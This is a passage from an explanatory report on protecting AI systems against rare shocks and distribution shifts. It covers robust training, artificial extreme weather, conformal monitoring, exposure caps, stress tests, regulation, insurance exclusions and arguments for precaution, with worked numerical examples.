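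On income data from Massachusetts, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. In all these tests, the same groups appeared in training and in use, and only their proportions changed.

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, tried to go slightly beyond the record. Someone who has sold an option can trade the underlying share to offset what they may owe, and the researchers trained a neural network to choose those trades. During training, an algorithm gave more weight to price paths on which the network did badly, and also bent each path a little in a harmful direction. For small changes, this adds two terms to the average loss:

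average loss + ε × (sensitivity to changes in the path) + √b × (standard deviation of losses across paths).

ε limits bending and b limits reweighting. The last term has this simple form if b is measured as a chi-squared divergence. In the firm's example, policy A's costs have a standard deviation of about 9.95 and B's have a standard deviation of zero, so even a small b favours B. Without the bad scenario, A's standard deviation is also zero, and reweighting has no effect. Bending can produce new paths, but only ones close to the recorded paths.

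The network was tested in simulated markets whose average return and volatility drifted steadily away from those in training. In the most distant test period, CVaR was 9.6% lower with reweighting alone, 13.1% lower with bending alone and 19.2% lower with both. The average result was about 1% worse. The method did less well in markets simulated from models fitted to the prices of five large American companies, where it lowered risk in six of ten comparisons and made no difference in three. The test years, 2024 and 2025, had milder falls than the earlier periods used for training and tuning, so the method wasn't tested on an unprecedented crash.

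Estimating CVaR is hard when q is very small, because the worst 0.1% of 10,000 scenarios is only ten cases. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead estimates CVaR from a tail fitted using extreme value theory. In four training runs, this made early training steadier, but the advantage became much smaller later.

A larger ambiguity set protects against more shifts but makes the system more cautious. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove an upper limit on how far a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) solution falls short of the best one after a shift. The limit is the sum of three terms. The first grows with the distance between the ambiguity set and the new conditions, the second is a penalty that grows with the size of the set, and the third doesn't depend on the set's size.

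Engineers need some information about the shift to choose the size well, and Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Their comparison favours DRO when engineers know the size of the shift but not its direction. If they know the direction but badly underestimate the size, *robust satisficing* can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss for normal conditions, then minimises how fast the loss can rise as conditions depart from normal.

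### Supplying the missing extremes

If the record lacks a bad scenario, engineers can add an artificial one. In the firm's example, a rough estimate of its cost is enough. If they add one artificial scenario to the 99 real ones and minimise CVaR, they will choose B as long as the scenario costs policy A more than 8.5. The true cost is 101, so they can underestimate it by a factor of more than ten and still choose B. If they minimised the mean instead, they would choose B only if they set the cost above 151. But if the scenario could never happen, choosing B would make the firm pay 1.5 more than necessary every time.

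The most direct way to generate examples of rare events is to run a physical simulator until they occur. A good sample of once-in-10,000-years heat waves would take at least 100,000 simulated years. *Rare-event sampling* avoids most of that simulation by stopping runs early if they seem unlikely to produce the event and copying those that seem likely to. Each copy carries only part of the original run's probability, so the estimated frequencies stay correct.

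The difficulty is telling early which runs are promising. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) did this with an AI model trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. At set times, the AI model forecast how each run would continue, and the algorithm copied the runs most likely to produce a week-long heat wave in early August.

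The researchers checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. For both France and the American Midwest, the 400 guided runs gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs did so only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. Fitting extreme value theory to 400 ordinary runs gave ranges that included the right answer, but for heat waves expected about once in 10,000 years, those ranges were up to four times as wide as the ones from the guided runs. For events that rare, guided sampling was generally over 100 times more efficient, although by one measure the gain for France was only about tenfold.

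This is strong evidence that the method finds PlaSim's own extremes. Lancelin and colleagues didn't test whether PlaSim's rare heat waves resemble real ones.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from real hurricanes instead. Their method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the starting weather in whatever direction brings the forecast closer to a chosen disaster. They minimised the sum of

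- the squared gap between the forecast and a target of very low pressure at a point near the American coast
- a penalty on changes to the starting weather
- a penalty on sudden jumps in the first hour, which would indicate an unnatural start.

Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and struck Canada. After 1,000 rounds of changes, the simulated Fiona turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. Its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940 hPa. The same method turned four other hurricanes into storms with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa.

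Some evidence suggests that the altered Fiona is realistic. Finer versions of the simulator produced a similar storm from the same starting conditions, with a pressure of 929 hPa on the finest grid. The storm strengthened by merging with a trough of cold air, where the temperature about 5.5 km up fell to −22 °C. That is only about 1 °C below a nearby weather station's record low for that date and hour.

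The simulator's grid was too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. Its ordinary forecast for Fiona never went below 976 hPa, while the real storm's pressure was 930 to 935 hPa. The strength of an altered storm also depends on how heavily the user penalizes changes to the starting weather. Fiona reached 896 hPa with no penalty, but only 940 hPa with five times the standard penalty. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size to the starting weather came close to the 919 hPa storm, and Hakim and Agrawal say its probability is unknown. A city could use such a storm to see which districts would flood, but not to decide how much a higher sea wall is worth.

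Tsao and colleagues had many real storms for comparison, so they could check the realism of StormGen, the rainfall generator described earlier, more thoroughly. Of the most severe 2% of reference storms, 45% had a close counterpart among the generated storms, compared with 33% in an equally large set of observed storms. The confidence intervals overlap, so the generated set was about as good as the observed set. With an older method, which moves recorded storms to new locations, only 3% had a close counterpart.

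But StormGen's storms tended to be too long and too wet. Starting from one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, it predicted a median of 268 mm over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore advise treating generated storms as possible scenarios, not as extra years of recorded data.

There is much less evidence on whether training with artificial extremes improves predictions of real ones. In a press release published by Smart Cities Dive, the group that ran the FourCastNet hurricane experiment claims that as few as five modelled extremes can substantially improve an AI weather model's ability to predict gray swans. The release gives no error figures. Hakim and Agrawal leave this kind of test to future work.

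### Combining learned models with physics or rules

NeuralGCM, the simulator that Hakim and Agrawal used, is one way to combine a learned model with physical equations. The equations calculate the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network trained on ERA5 corrects for processes too small for the grid. The weak forecast of Fiona came from NeuralGCM's coarsest version, so it is poor evidence about such hybrids in general, but it does show that including physics isn't enough if the grid is too coarse for the event.

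Lancelin and colleagues gave the AI model a more limited role, using it only to choose which runs of a physical model to copy. This produced accurate heat wave frequencies, because the AI model's mistakes wasted computing time without changing the weather in any run. When they ran the AI model 50,000 times on its own, it got the frequencies wrong even for events expected every decade or so. An older form of rare-event sampling, which uses the physical model without the AI model and copies runs that are already hot, found no heat waves much beyond the once-in-a-century level, as if their severity had an upper limit.

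This arrangement protects against errors in the AI model but not in the physical model, which isn't always the more reliable of the two. In the comparisons on record-breaking weather, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was less accurate than AI for heat.

Outside weather forecasting, the trusted part is often a set of fixed rules. Dai and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which rule out a forbidden action, from instructions and training penalties, which only make it less likely. In a power grid, for example, an AI agent could propose how to route the electricity, and a separate program would reject any plan that exceeds a line's capacity, however unusual the conditions. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't include a trial of such a system.

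A hard limit can work even if the bad scenario is missing from the data. If a rule caps policy A's cost at 5 in every scenario, its worst-5% average falls from 21 to 1.8, and A is better than B on both measures. But the limit has to hold during the shock. For example, an instruction to sell a share once it falls by 5% doesn't cap the loss at 5% if nobody is buying.

A rule also doesn't protect markets outside its scope. During the flash crash, the five-second halt in E-mini trading didn't stop many individual shares from falling further.

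### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how much each input differs from the training data, for instance by its distance from the nearest training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the system hands the case to a fallback.

Suppose a service makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and its detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 90% of unfamiliar ones for staff to handle. In normal conditions, staff receive about 10 cases an hour, nearly all of them false alarms. If a shock makes every input unfamiliar, they receive 900 an hour, and the detector misses the other 100. The detector is working as designed, but a team sized for 10 cases an hour would be overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote assistants were in the blackout.

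Such a detector also can't recognise a concept shift, because the inputs still look the same. The homes that Zillow overpaid for in 2021 may have looked ordinary. A detector might not have helped the weather models trained without strong storms either, because many of their failed forecasts began while the storm was still within the range of their training data.

Engineers can instead monitor the system's errors. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put an interval around each forecast. For a 90% interval, engineers can find the 90th smallest error, ignoring signs, among 99 held-out cases, then add it to and subtract it from each new forecast. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out cases, the interval has at least a 90% probability of containing the true value. This probability, called *coverage*, is an average over all cases, so the intervals could miss the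 true value on every storm day and still have 90% coverage if storm days are rare.

After a shift, the promise no longer holds. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, therefore keeps adjusting the intervals. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the miss rate used to set the interval at step t, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. When αₜ reaches zero, the interval covers every possible value and can't miss.

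Adding up these steps shows that if αₜ starts at 10%, the number of misses in T forecasts can't exceed 0.1T + 11, whatever happens to the data. That is at most 11.1% of 1,000 forecasts, but misses can reach 30% of the first 50. The 90% coverage is therefore a long-run average and isn't guaranteed in the days after a shock.

Suppose a shift is so large that no interval based on the old errors would contain the new values. If αₜ is 10% when it happens, the method misses 12 times in a row before its interval becomes unlimited. It then alternates between nine unlimited intervals and one miss until it has enough new errors. This meets the long-run guarantee, but unlimited intervals are useless for planning.

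Smaller shifts are easier to handle in practice. The study of AI agent evaluation applied the method to agents' hourly scores. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the method's intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. In stable periods, they were 8% wider than ordinary conformal intervals.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) shows that average coverage can hide a slow recovery from a sudden shift. In two simulated settings with a 90% target, the adaptive method averaged 91–96% coverage with four prediction models. But when coverage was measured over a moving window of 250 steps, existing methods did not reliably stay near the target after the shift. A new version that also adjusts its earlier predictions stayed close to 90%.

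Recovery times also depend on how researchers measure them. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) measures recovery from when coverage over the last 100 steps falls below 89% until it returns to that level. If misses were independent and occurred at the target rate of 10%, about 30% of 100-step windows would fall below 89% coverage by chance, so some of the measured dips may have little to do with the shift.

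Misses can also trigger the handover to a fallback. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) presents a method that adds up the gap between target and actual coverage and signals a shift when the total passes a threshold. For example, if coverage drops from 90% to 60%, the system makes 0.3 extra misses per forecast, so a threshold of 15 extra misses takes about 50 forecasts to reach. If coverage drops only to 85%, it takes about 300. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

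All these methods work only if the operator quickly learns whether a forecast was right. A power company knows the next day how much electricity its customers used. Zillow learned a home's resale price only months after buying it, and by then it could have bought thousands more at prices that were too high.

### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What engineers must know in advance | Cost in ordinary conditions |
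|---|---|---|
| Training for bad cases | Examples of the bad cases, or the likely size or direction of the shift | Average result about 1% worse in the hedging trial |
| Artificial extremes | A simulator that is still accurate in extreme conditions | Computing time, and wasted protection if the events are unrealistic |
| Physics or fixed rules | Laws or limits that still hold during the shock | Computing time, and some good actions blocked |
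| Detection and fallback | What normal conditions look like, and a fallback with enough capacity | False alarms, and intervals 8% wider in the agent trial |

The drawbacks in the table can't be compared directly because the trials measured different things. Engineers can better choose a protection by considering what it requires them to know in advance. A bank with good records of several recessions can use DRO to prepare for a different mix of the same borrowers. A city with no record of a great flood needs a simulator or a physical limit, because reweighting past data can't add an event that isn't in it. Detection requires the least knowledge of the shock, but it limits harm only if the system can tolerate some errors before the alarm and has a safe fallback.

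The methods can also work together. Artificial extremes provide the bad cases required for CVaR training, and a hard limit can contain losses while a detector is still counting misses. The combination fails if its parts share a mistake, for example if engineers use the same inaccurate simulator to create the training storms and to test the fallback.

None of these trials compares the methods on the same shock. The hurricane experiment would suit such a comparison, because ordinary training without strong storms failed so clearly. Researchers could add CVaR training to one set of models, artificial hurricanes to another and a detector to a third, then test them all on the same 20 storms. CVaR training alone would probably help little, since the data would still contain no strong hurricanes. The artificial storms might help much more, but only if the simulator that produced them could resolve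 a hurricane's core.

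## Risk management: practices, rules and their record

A company that uses AI can prepare for a shock by trying to predict it or by limiting the damage it could do. Limiting the damage doesn't require knowing when the shock will come or what will cause it, so Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, recommend managing the size of possible outcomes rather than their probability. They describe risk as a triangle of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is how much damage the water does to each house. Reducing any of these reduces the risk, and a company can reduce its exposure and vulnerability even when it can't prevent the hazard, such as a flood or a housing crash.

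Limits are also useful when nobody can tell whether a forecast is right. Melnikov (2026), in *Markets Are Underestimating Risk in a Fast, Fragile World*, reports that models from his employer, the software company SAS, gave the median large American company a high chance of default by the standards of the years since 1999, but lenders were charging companies little extra interest for that risk. He asks whether the models, the markets or both are missing something. A bank can protect itself without waiting for the answer by limiting how much it lends to any one industry.

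### What an exposure cap costs

An *exposure cap* is a fixed upper limit on how much a system can put at risk. Suppose a company uses a model to buy homes and holds 10,000 of them at $300,000 each, or $3 billion in total. If prices fall by 15%, it loses $450 million. With a cap of 1,000 homes, it loses $45 million, even though the model's error is the same.

To see what the cap costs, suppose the company earns $9,000 per home in a year without a price fall and resells all its homes once a year. It has $300 million of its own money, borrows whatever else it needs, and pays its profits to its owners every year.

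| Homes held | Profit in a good year | Loss if prices fall 15% | Price fall that wipes out the company's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no cap) | $90 million | $450 million | 10% |
| 6,000 | $54 million | $270 million | 17% |
| 1,000 | $9 million | $45 million | 100% |

The cap of 1,000 homes gives up $81 million in every good year. If a 15% fall comes once in 20 years, holding 10,000 homes earns an average of 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 450, or $63 million a year, compared with $6.3 million under the cap. Based on average earnings alone, the cap is better only if falls come more often than once in six years.

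But that average assumes the company is still in business after a fall. Without a cap, it would lose more than all its own money in a single 15% fall, and the chance of at least one such fall in ten years is 40%. A cap of 6,000 homes would let it survive such a fall and would cost $36 million in a good year, much less than the cap of 1,000. Choosing the higher cap requires a judgement about how far prices could fall, but not about when. The lower cap requires neither judgement, because the company could buy 1,000 homes without borrowing and would owe nothing if they became worthless.

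The case for caps on holdings rests mostly on arithmetic of this kind. This is fairly strong evidence, because smaller holdings mean a smaller loss whatever makes prices fall. The benefit may be larger than calculated, since a company that has to sell 10,000 homes in a hurry will push prices down further than one selling 1,000.

A cap still has to limit the right kind of exposure. A limit of 1,000 homes in each of ten cities gives little protection if prices fall in all ten. A cap on one company also does not protect the market if nine competitors buy similar homes using similar models. The pressure to loosen caps is greatest after several good years, when they have reduced profits the most without preventing any losses.

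### Operating limits and stress tests

An *operating limit* specifies the conditions in which a system may run, such as the weather, the size of a trade or the type of patient. Engineers base it on the conditions they have tested. When conditions go outside the limit, the operator stops the system or switches to a fallback. Waymo, for example, took its cars off the road before storms.

If the operator relies on a forecast, the limit needs a margin for forecast error. Suppose delivery drones can fly safely in winds of up to 15 metres per second, and forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. A drone sent out on a forecast of 15 has a 50% chance of meeting winds above the safe limit. To cut that chance to 5%, the operator has to ground the drones whenever the forecast is above 11.7, and so loses many days that would have been safe.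 Even this margin would be too small if the forecasts came from a model that underestimates the strongest winds, as several AI models do.

In a *stress test*, people describe a bad scenario, work out what the system would do in it, and compare the losses with what the organisation can bear. The result depends on the scenario they choose. The bank Dexia passed a stress test in July 2011 and had to be rescued that October.

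A *reverse stress test* starts from ruin and works back to the events that could cause it. For the home buyer without a cap, ruin is a loss of $300 million, or $30,000 per home. A 10% fall in prices would cause it, as would a 5% fall combined with a five-month delay in sales, if each home costs $3,000 a month to hold. An ordinary stress test that varies one thing at a time could easily miss that combination.

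The same method works for a fleet of robotaxis. Suppose 800 cars share 70 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The assistants fall behind once the average car asks for help more than about once every 11 minutes. A planner can calculate this limit without knowing whether the cars will need help because of dark traffic lights, rubble or smoke.

Someone still has to judge which of these ruinous scenarios are plausible enough to guard against, and may dismiss the one that later happens. The case for reverse stress tests also rests more on reasoning than on trials. Their main advantage is that they can reveal a breaking point no one had thought to look for.

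### Spare capacity and automatic halts

If each of the 800 cars asks for help every five minutes, the fleet needs at least 160 assistants, or 90 more than it has. Keeping 90 extra people on duty around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $24 million a year, and they would have nothing to do on almost all days. The operator might do better to reduce demand for help, for example by building cars that can park safely without asking or by withdrawing half the fleet as soon as the queue begins to grow. Whatever it chooses must also keep working during the shock, since extra assistants can't help if the same power cut disconnects them from the cars.

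An *automatic halt* stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. In 2012, after a faulty software installation at the American stockbroker Knight Capital, the firm's system sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. If the losses built up evenly, a halt after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

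Halts across a whole market have a more mixed record. The five-second pause in the flash crash seems to have steadied only the market it covered. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. They suspected that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the rule, so the rule can't have been the only cause.

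A system also needs a safe state to stop in when it is halted. A share-trading program can usually stop sending orders without hurting anyone, though it may be left holding shares it meant to sell. But a self-driving car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance.

### Staged release and near misses

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and expands the release only if it finds none. Knight copied its new program to its servers over several days but started using it everywhere on the same morning. If it had tried the program on 1% of orders first, the loss might have been a few million dollars.

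The method works well for faults that appear quickly and in ordinary conditions, but badly for faults that depend on scale. Ten robotaxis can't overwhelm 70 assistants, so a trial with ten cars won't show whether 800 would. An operator can partly make up for this by shrinking the fallback in proportion to the fleet. Ten cars with one assistant are a fairer test of 800 cars with 80, although ten cars still can't cause a citywide traffic jam.

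Monitoring after release includes the statistical methods for detecting shifts, as well as recording complaints, handovers to people and *near misses*, events that almost caused serious harm. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system for pilots, which NASA has run since 1976.

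Near misses help operators estimate the risk of disaster because they are more common than disasters. An operator that has gone three years without a disaster can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no more than about one a year. But if it records 50 near misses in a year, and about one in 100 such events ends in disaster, it can expect a disaster roughly every two years. The one-in-100 figure is usually a guess, and the estimate fails if the worst disasters have causes that never produce a near miss.

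Air travel has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, radar and pilot training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. Reports help only if someone reads them. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, one of the firm's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but no one acted on them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Its *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings.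 Backup or fail-safe plans are one optional way to achieve this. Developers must also limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning. For example, a pricing model could learn from prices that its own purchases have raised.

Article 15 doesn't mention rare extremes. A developer could declare 99% accuracy without reporting the harm done by errors in the other 1% of cases. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires developers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. That wording would allow a limit on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, but also a limit on the error rate alone.

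Rules on monitoring address the problem more directly. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on how it interacts with other AI systems. This data could reveal shared failures that tests of a single system miss. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans, so it isn't yet clear how much companies will have to do.

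Most of these rules aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

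Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, starting on 2 August 2026 according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The duty also applies to harm that has already happened, so developers may not have to report near misses.

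American bank supervisors have moved towards looser rules. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for these systems.

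For the models it does cover, the guidance recommends that banks get reviews from independent experts with enough standing to force changes, compare the models' outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor the models as markets and customers change. It advises banks that urgently need a model before it has been validated to consider limiting its use. The guidance suggests testing on data from a different period and analysing outliers, but it doesn't list a test under extreme conditions. Large banks also undergo stress tests of their capital under separate rules, but passing one doesn't show how each model would behave in a crisis. The guidance's most useful advice about shocks is to assess risk across models as well as individually, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together.

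The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to cover all industries. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists it among the most notable voluntary frameworks. NIST divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The framework is more explicit about unfamiliar conditions than the other two texts, since it recommends showing that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also recommends procedures for responding to previously unknown risks and for switching a system off.

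| | Binding? | Typical performance | Rare extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | Declared accuracy, tests against set thresholds | General resilience, with backup plans optional |
| US bank guidance | No | Outputs compared with outcomes, monitoring | Outlier analysis, and risk from shared data or assumptions |
| NIST framework | No | Regular measurement | Safe failure beyond known limits |

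None of the three specifies how large a shock a system must survive. Rules for dams often do, by naming a flood that the dam has to withstand. A similar standard would be hard to set for a general-purpose chatbot but much easier for a robotaxi fleet, where a regulator could require the operator to handle a power cut across half a city. It is too early to judge the record of these rules, because the main European requirements don't apply yet and the American guidance is less than a year old.

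### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, writes standard policy wordings that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes a general liability policy's cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes only the cover for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage caused by products or finished work.

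These exclusions depend on the definition of generative AI, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot, but insurers and clients could argue over whether a model that only produces a price or a risk score creates a "response". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no leading court case yet shows how judges will read the exclusions.

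In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional advisers and pension plan trustees. It removes cover for almost any use or development of AI.

It isn't clear how widely insurers use these clauses. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expects rapid adoption, but says some insurers may prefer to charge more for AI risks rather than lose customers.

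Existing insurance policies may cover AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts supply chains, where a cyber or property policy might pay for the lost business. An insurer might not know that thousands of its clients depend on the same platform.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay out $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed about $132 million only once in 1,000 years. If investors want a return of 8% a year on the money they set aside for bad years, the insurer can charge each company about $10,200 a year.

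Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI system, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The expected payout is still $100 million a year, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $10 billion. To cover that, it needs about $9.2 billion from investors, which costs over $730 million a year. The premium rises to about $83,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and few companies would pay that. The insurer could instead limit its total payout to $1 billion, but each client would get only $100,000 of its $1 million loss if the system failed.

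Spitz and Desbiey cite the pandemic, which disrupted businesses in many industries and regions at once, as an example of linked losses that insurers have already faced, and they expect such losses to continue. However, linked losses don't seem to be the main reason for the AI exclusions so far. Lam attributes the exclusions to the novelty of the risk and insurers' need for stability. McMullin points to the growing number of lawsuits, which rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025 according to the insurance broker Gallagher. Most of those cases concern issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, which usually reach insurers one at a time.

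### Precaution and its victims

Taleb's argument for precaution starts from ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. An activity with a 1% chance of ruin each year has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, and earlier profits can't make up for the ruin. Taleb concludes that people who want to take a risk should have to prove it is safe if it could cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole society. He accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for dangers that don't spread as infections do, such as car crashes.

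The usual objection is that caution also harms people. By Waymo's own figures, keeping its cars off the road until their safety was beyond doubt would have led to about 841 more crashes with injuries. Regulators may give these avoided crashes too little weight because the people who were spared can't be identified, whereas a stalled robotaxi is easy to see.

Taleb's limit on the rule answers much of this objection. Robotaxis and home-buying models can bankrupt a company or hurt many people, but they are unlikely to ruin a society, so their benefits should count in full. The objection is harder to answer when either allowing or banning a technology could lead to ruin. A ban on AI in biology might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also delay the vaccine that would have stopped a natural one, so the rule gives no clear answer. Applying the rule also requires telling a real possibility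 of ruin from an imagined one, and people can always invent a story in which a new technology ends in disaster.

European law takes a precautionary approach to a few uses of AI. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the Act's bans on biometric mass surveillance with American reliance on voluntary guidelines. Those bans protect people's rights more than they guard against rare shocks.

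Taleb also proposes that people who make risky decisions should bear part of the losses, which he calls having "skin in the game". His favourite example is the law of Hammurabi in ancient Babylon, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more than any inspector about where he has saved on materials, so the threat works even if no one else can spot the danger.

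Without such a rule, everyone who could impose the cap on the home buyer has a reason not to. A manager who gets 1% of each year's profit earns $900,000 in a good year with 10,000 homes, but $90,000 with the cap of 1,000. When prices fall, the manager loses only that year's bonus. The owners can lose at most their $300 million, so in a 15% fall the lenders bear the other $150 million of the loss.

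Holding back the bonuses for ten years and cancelling them after a fall would not be enough here, because the manager would still have a 60% chance of collecting $9 million, far more than they could ever earn with the cap. Also making the manager pay 1% of the losses would do more to change their choice, because a 15% fall would then cost them $4.5 million without the cap and $450,000 with it. On average the manager would still earn more without the cap, but most people would think hard before risking a debt of $4.5 million, as the company should before risking $450 million.

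Personal liability can also make people too careful. A hospital manager who would be blamed for an AI system's mistakes, but not for deaths it could have prevented, has a good reason never to switch it on. And no one can repay a loss much larger than everything they own, so for the largest disasters the threat of liability can only discourage people from taking the risk. The new insurance exclusions have a similar effect, probably unintentionally. A company without cover has to pay for its AI failures, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but its victims may get nothing if it goes bankrupt before paying them.
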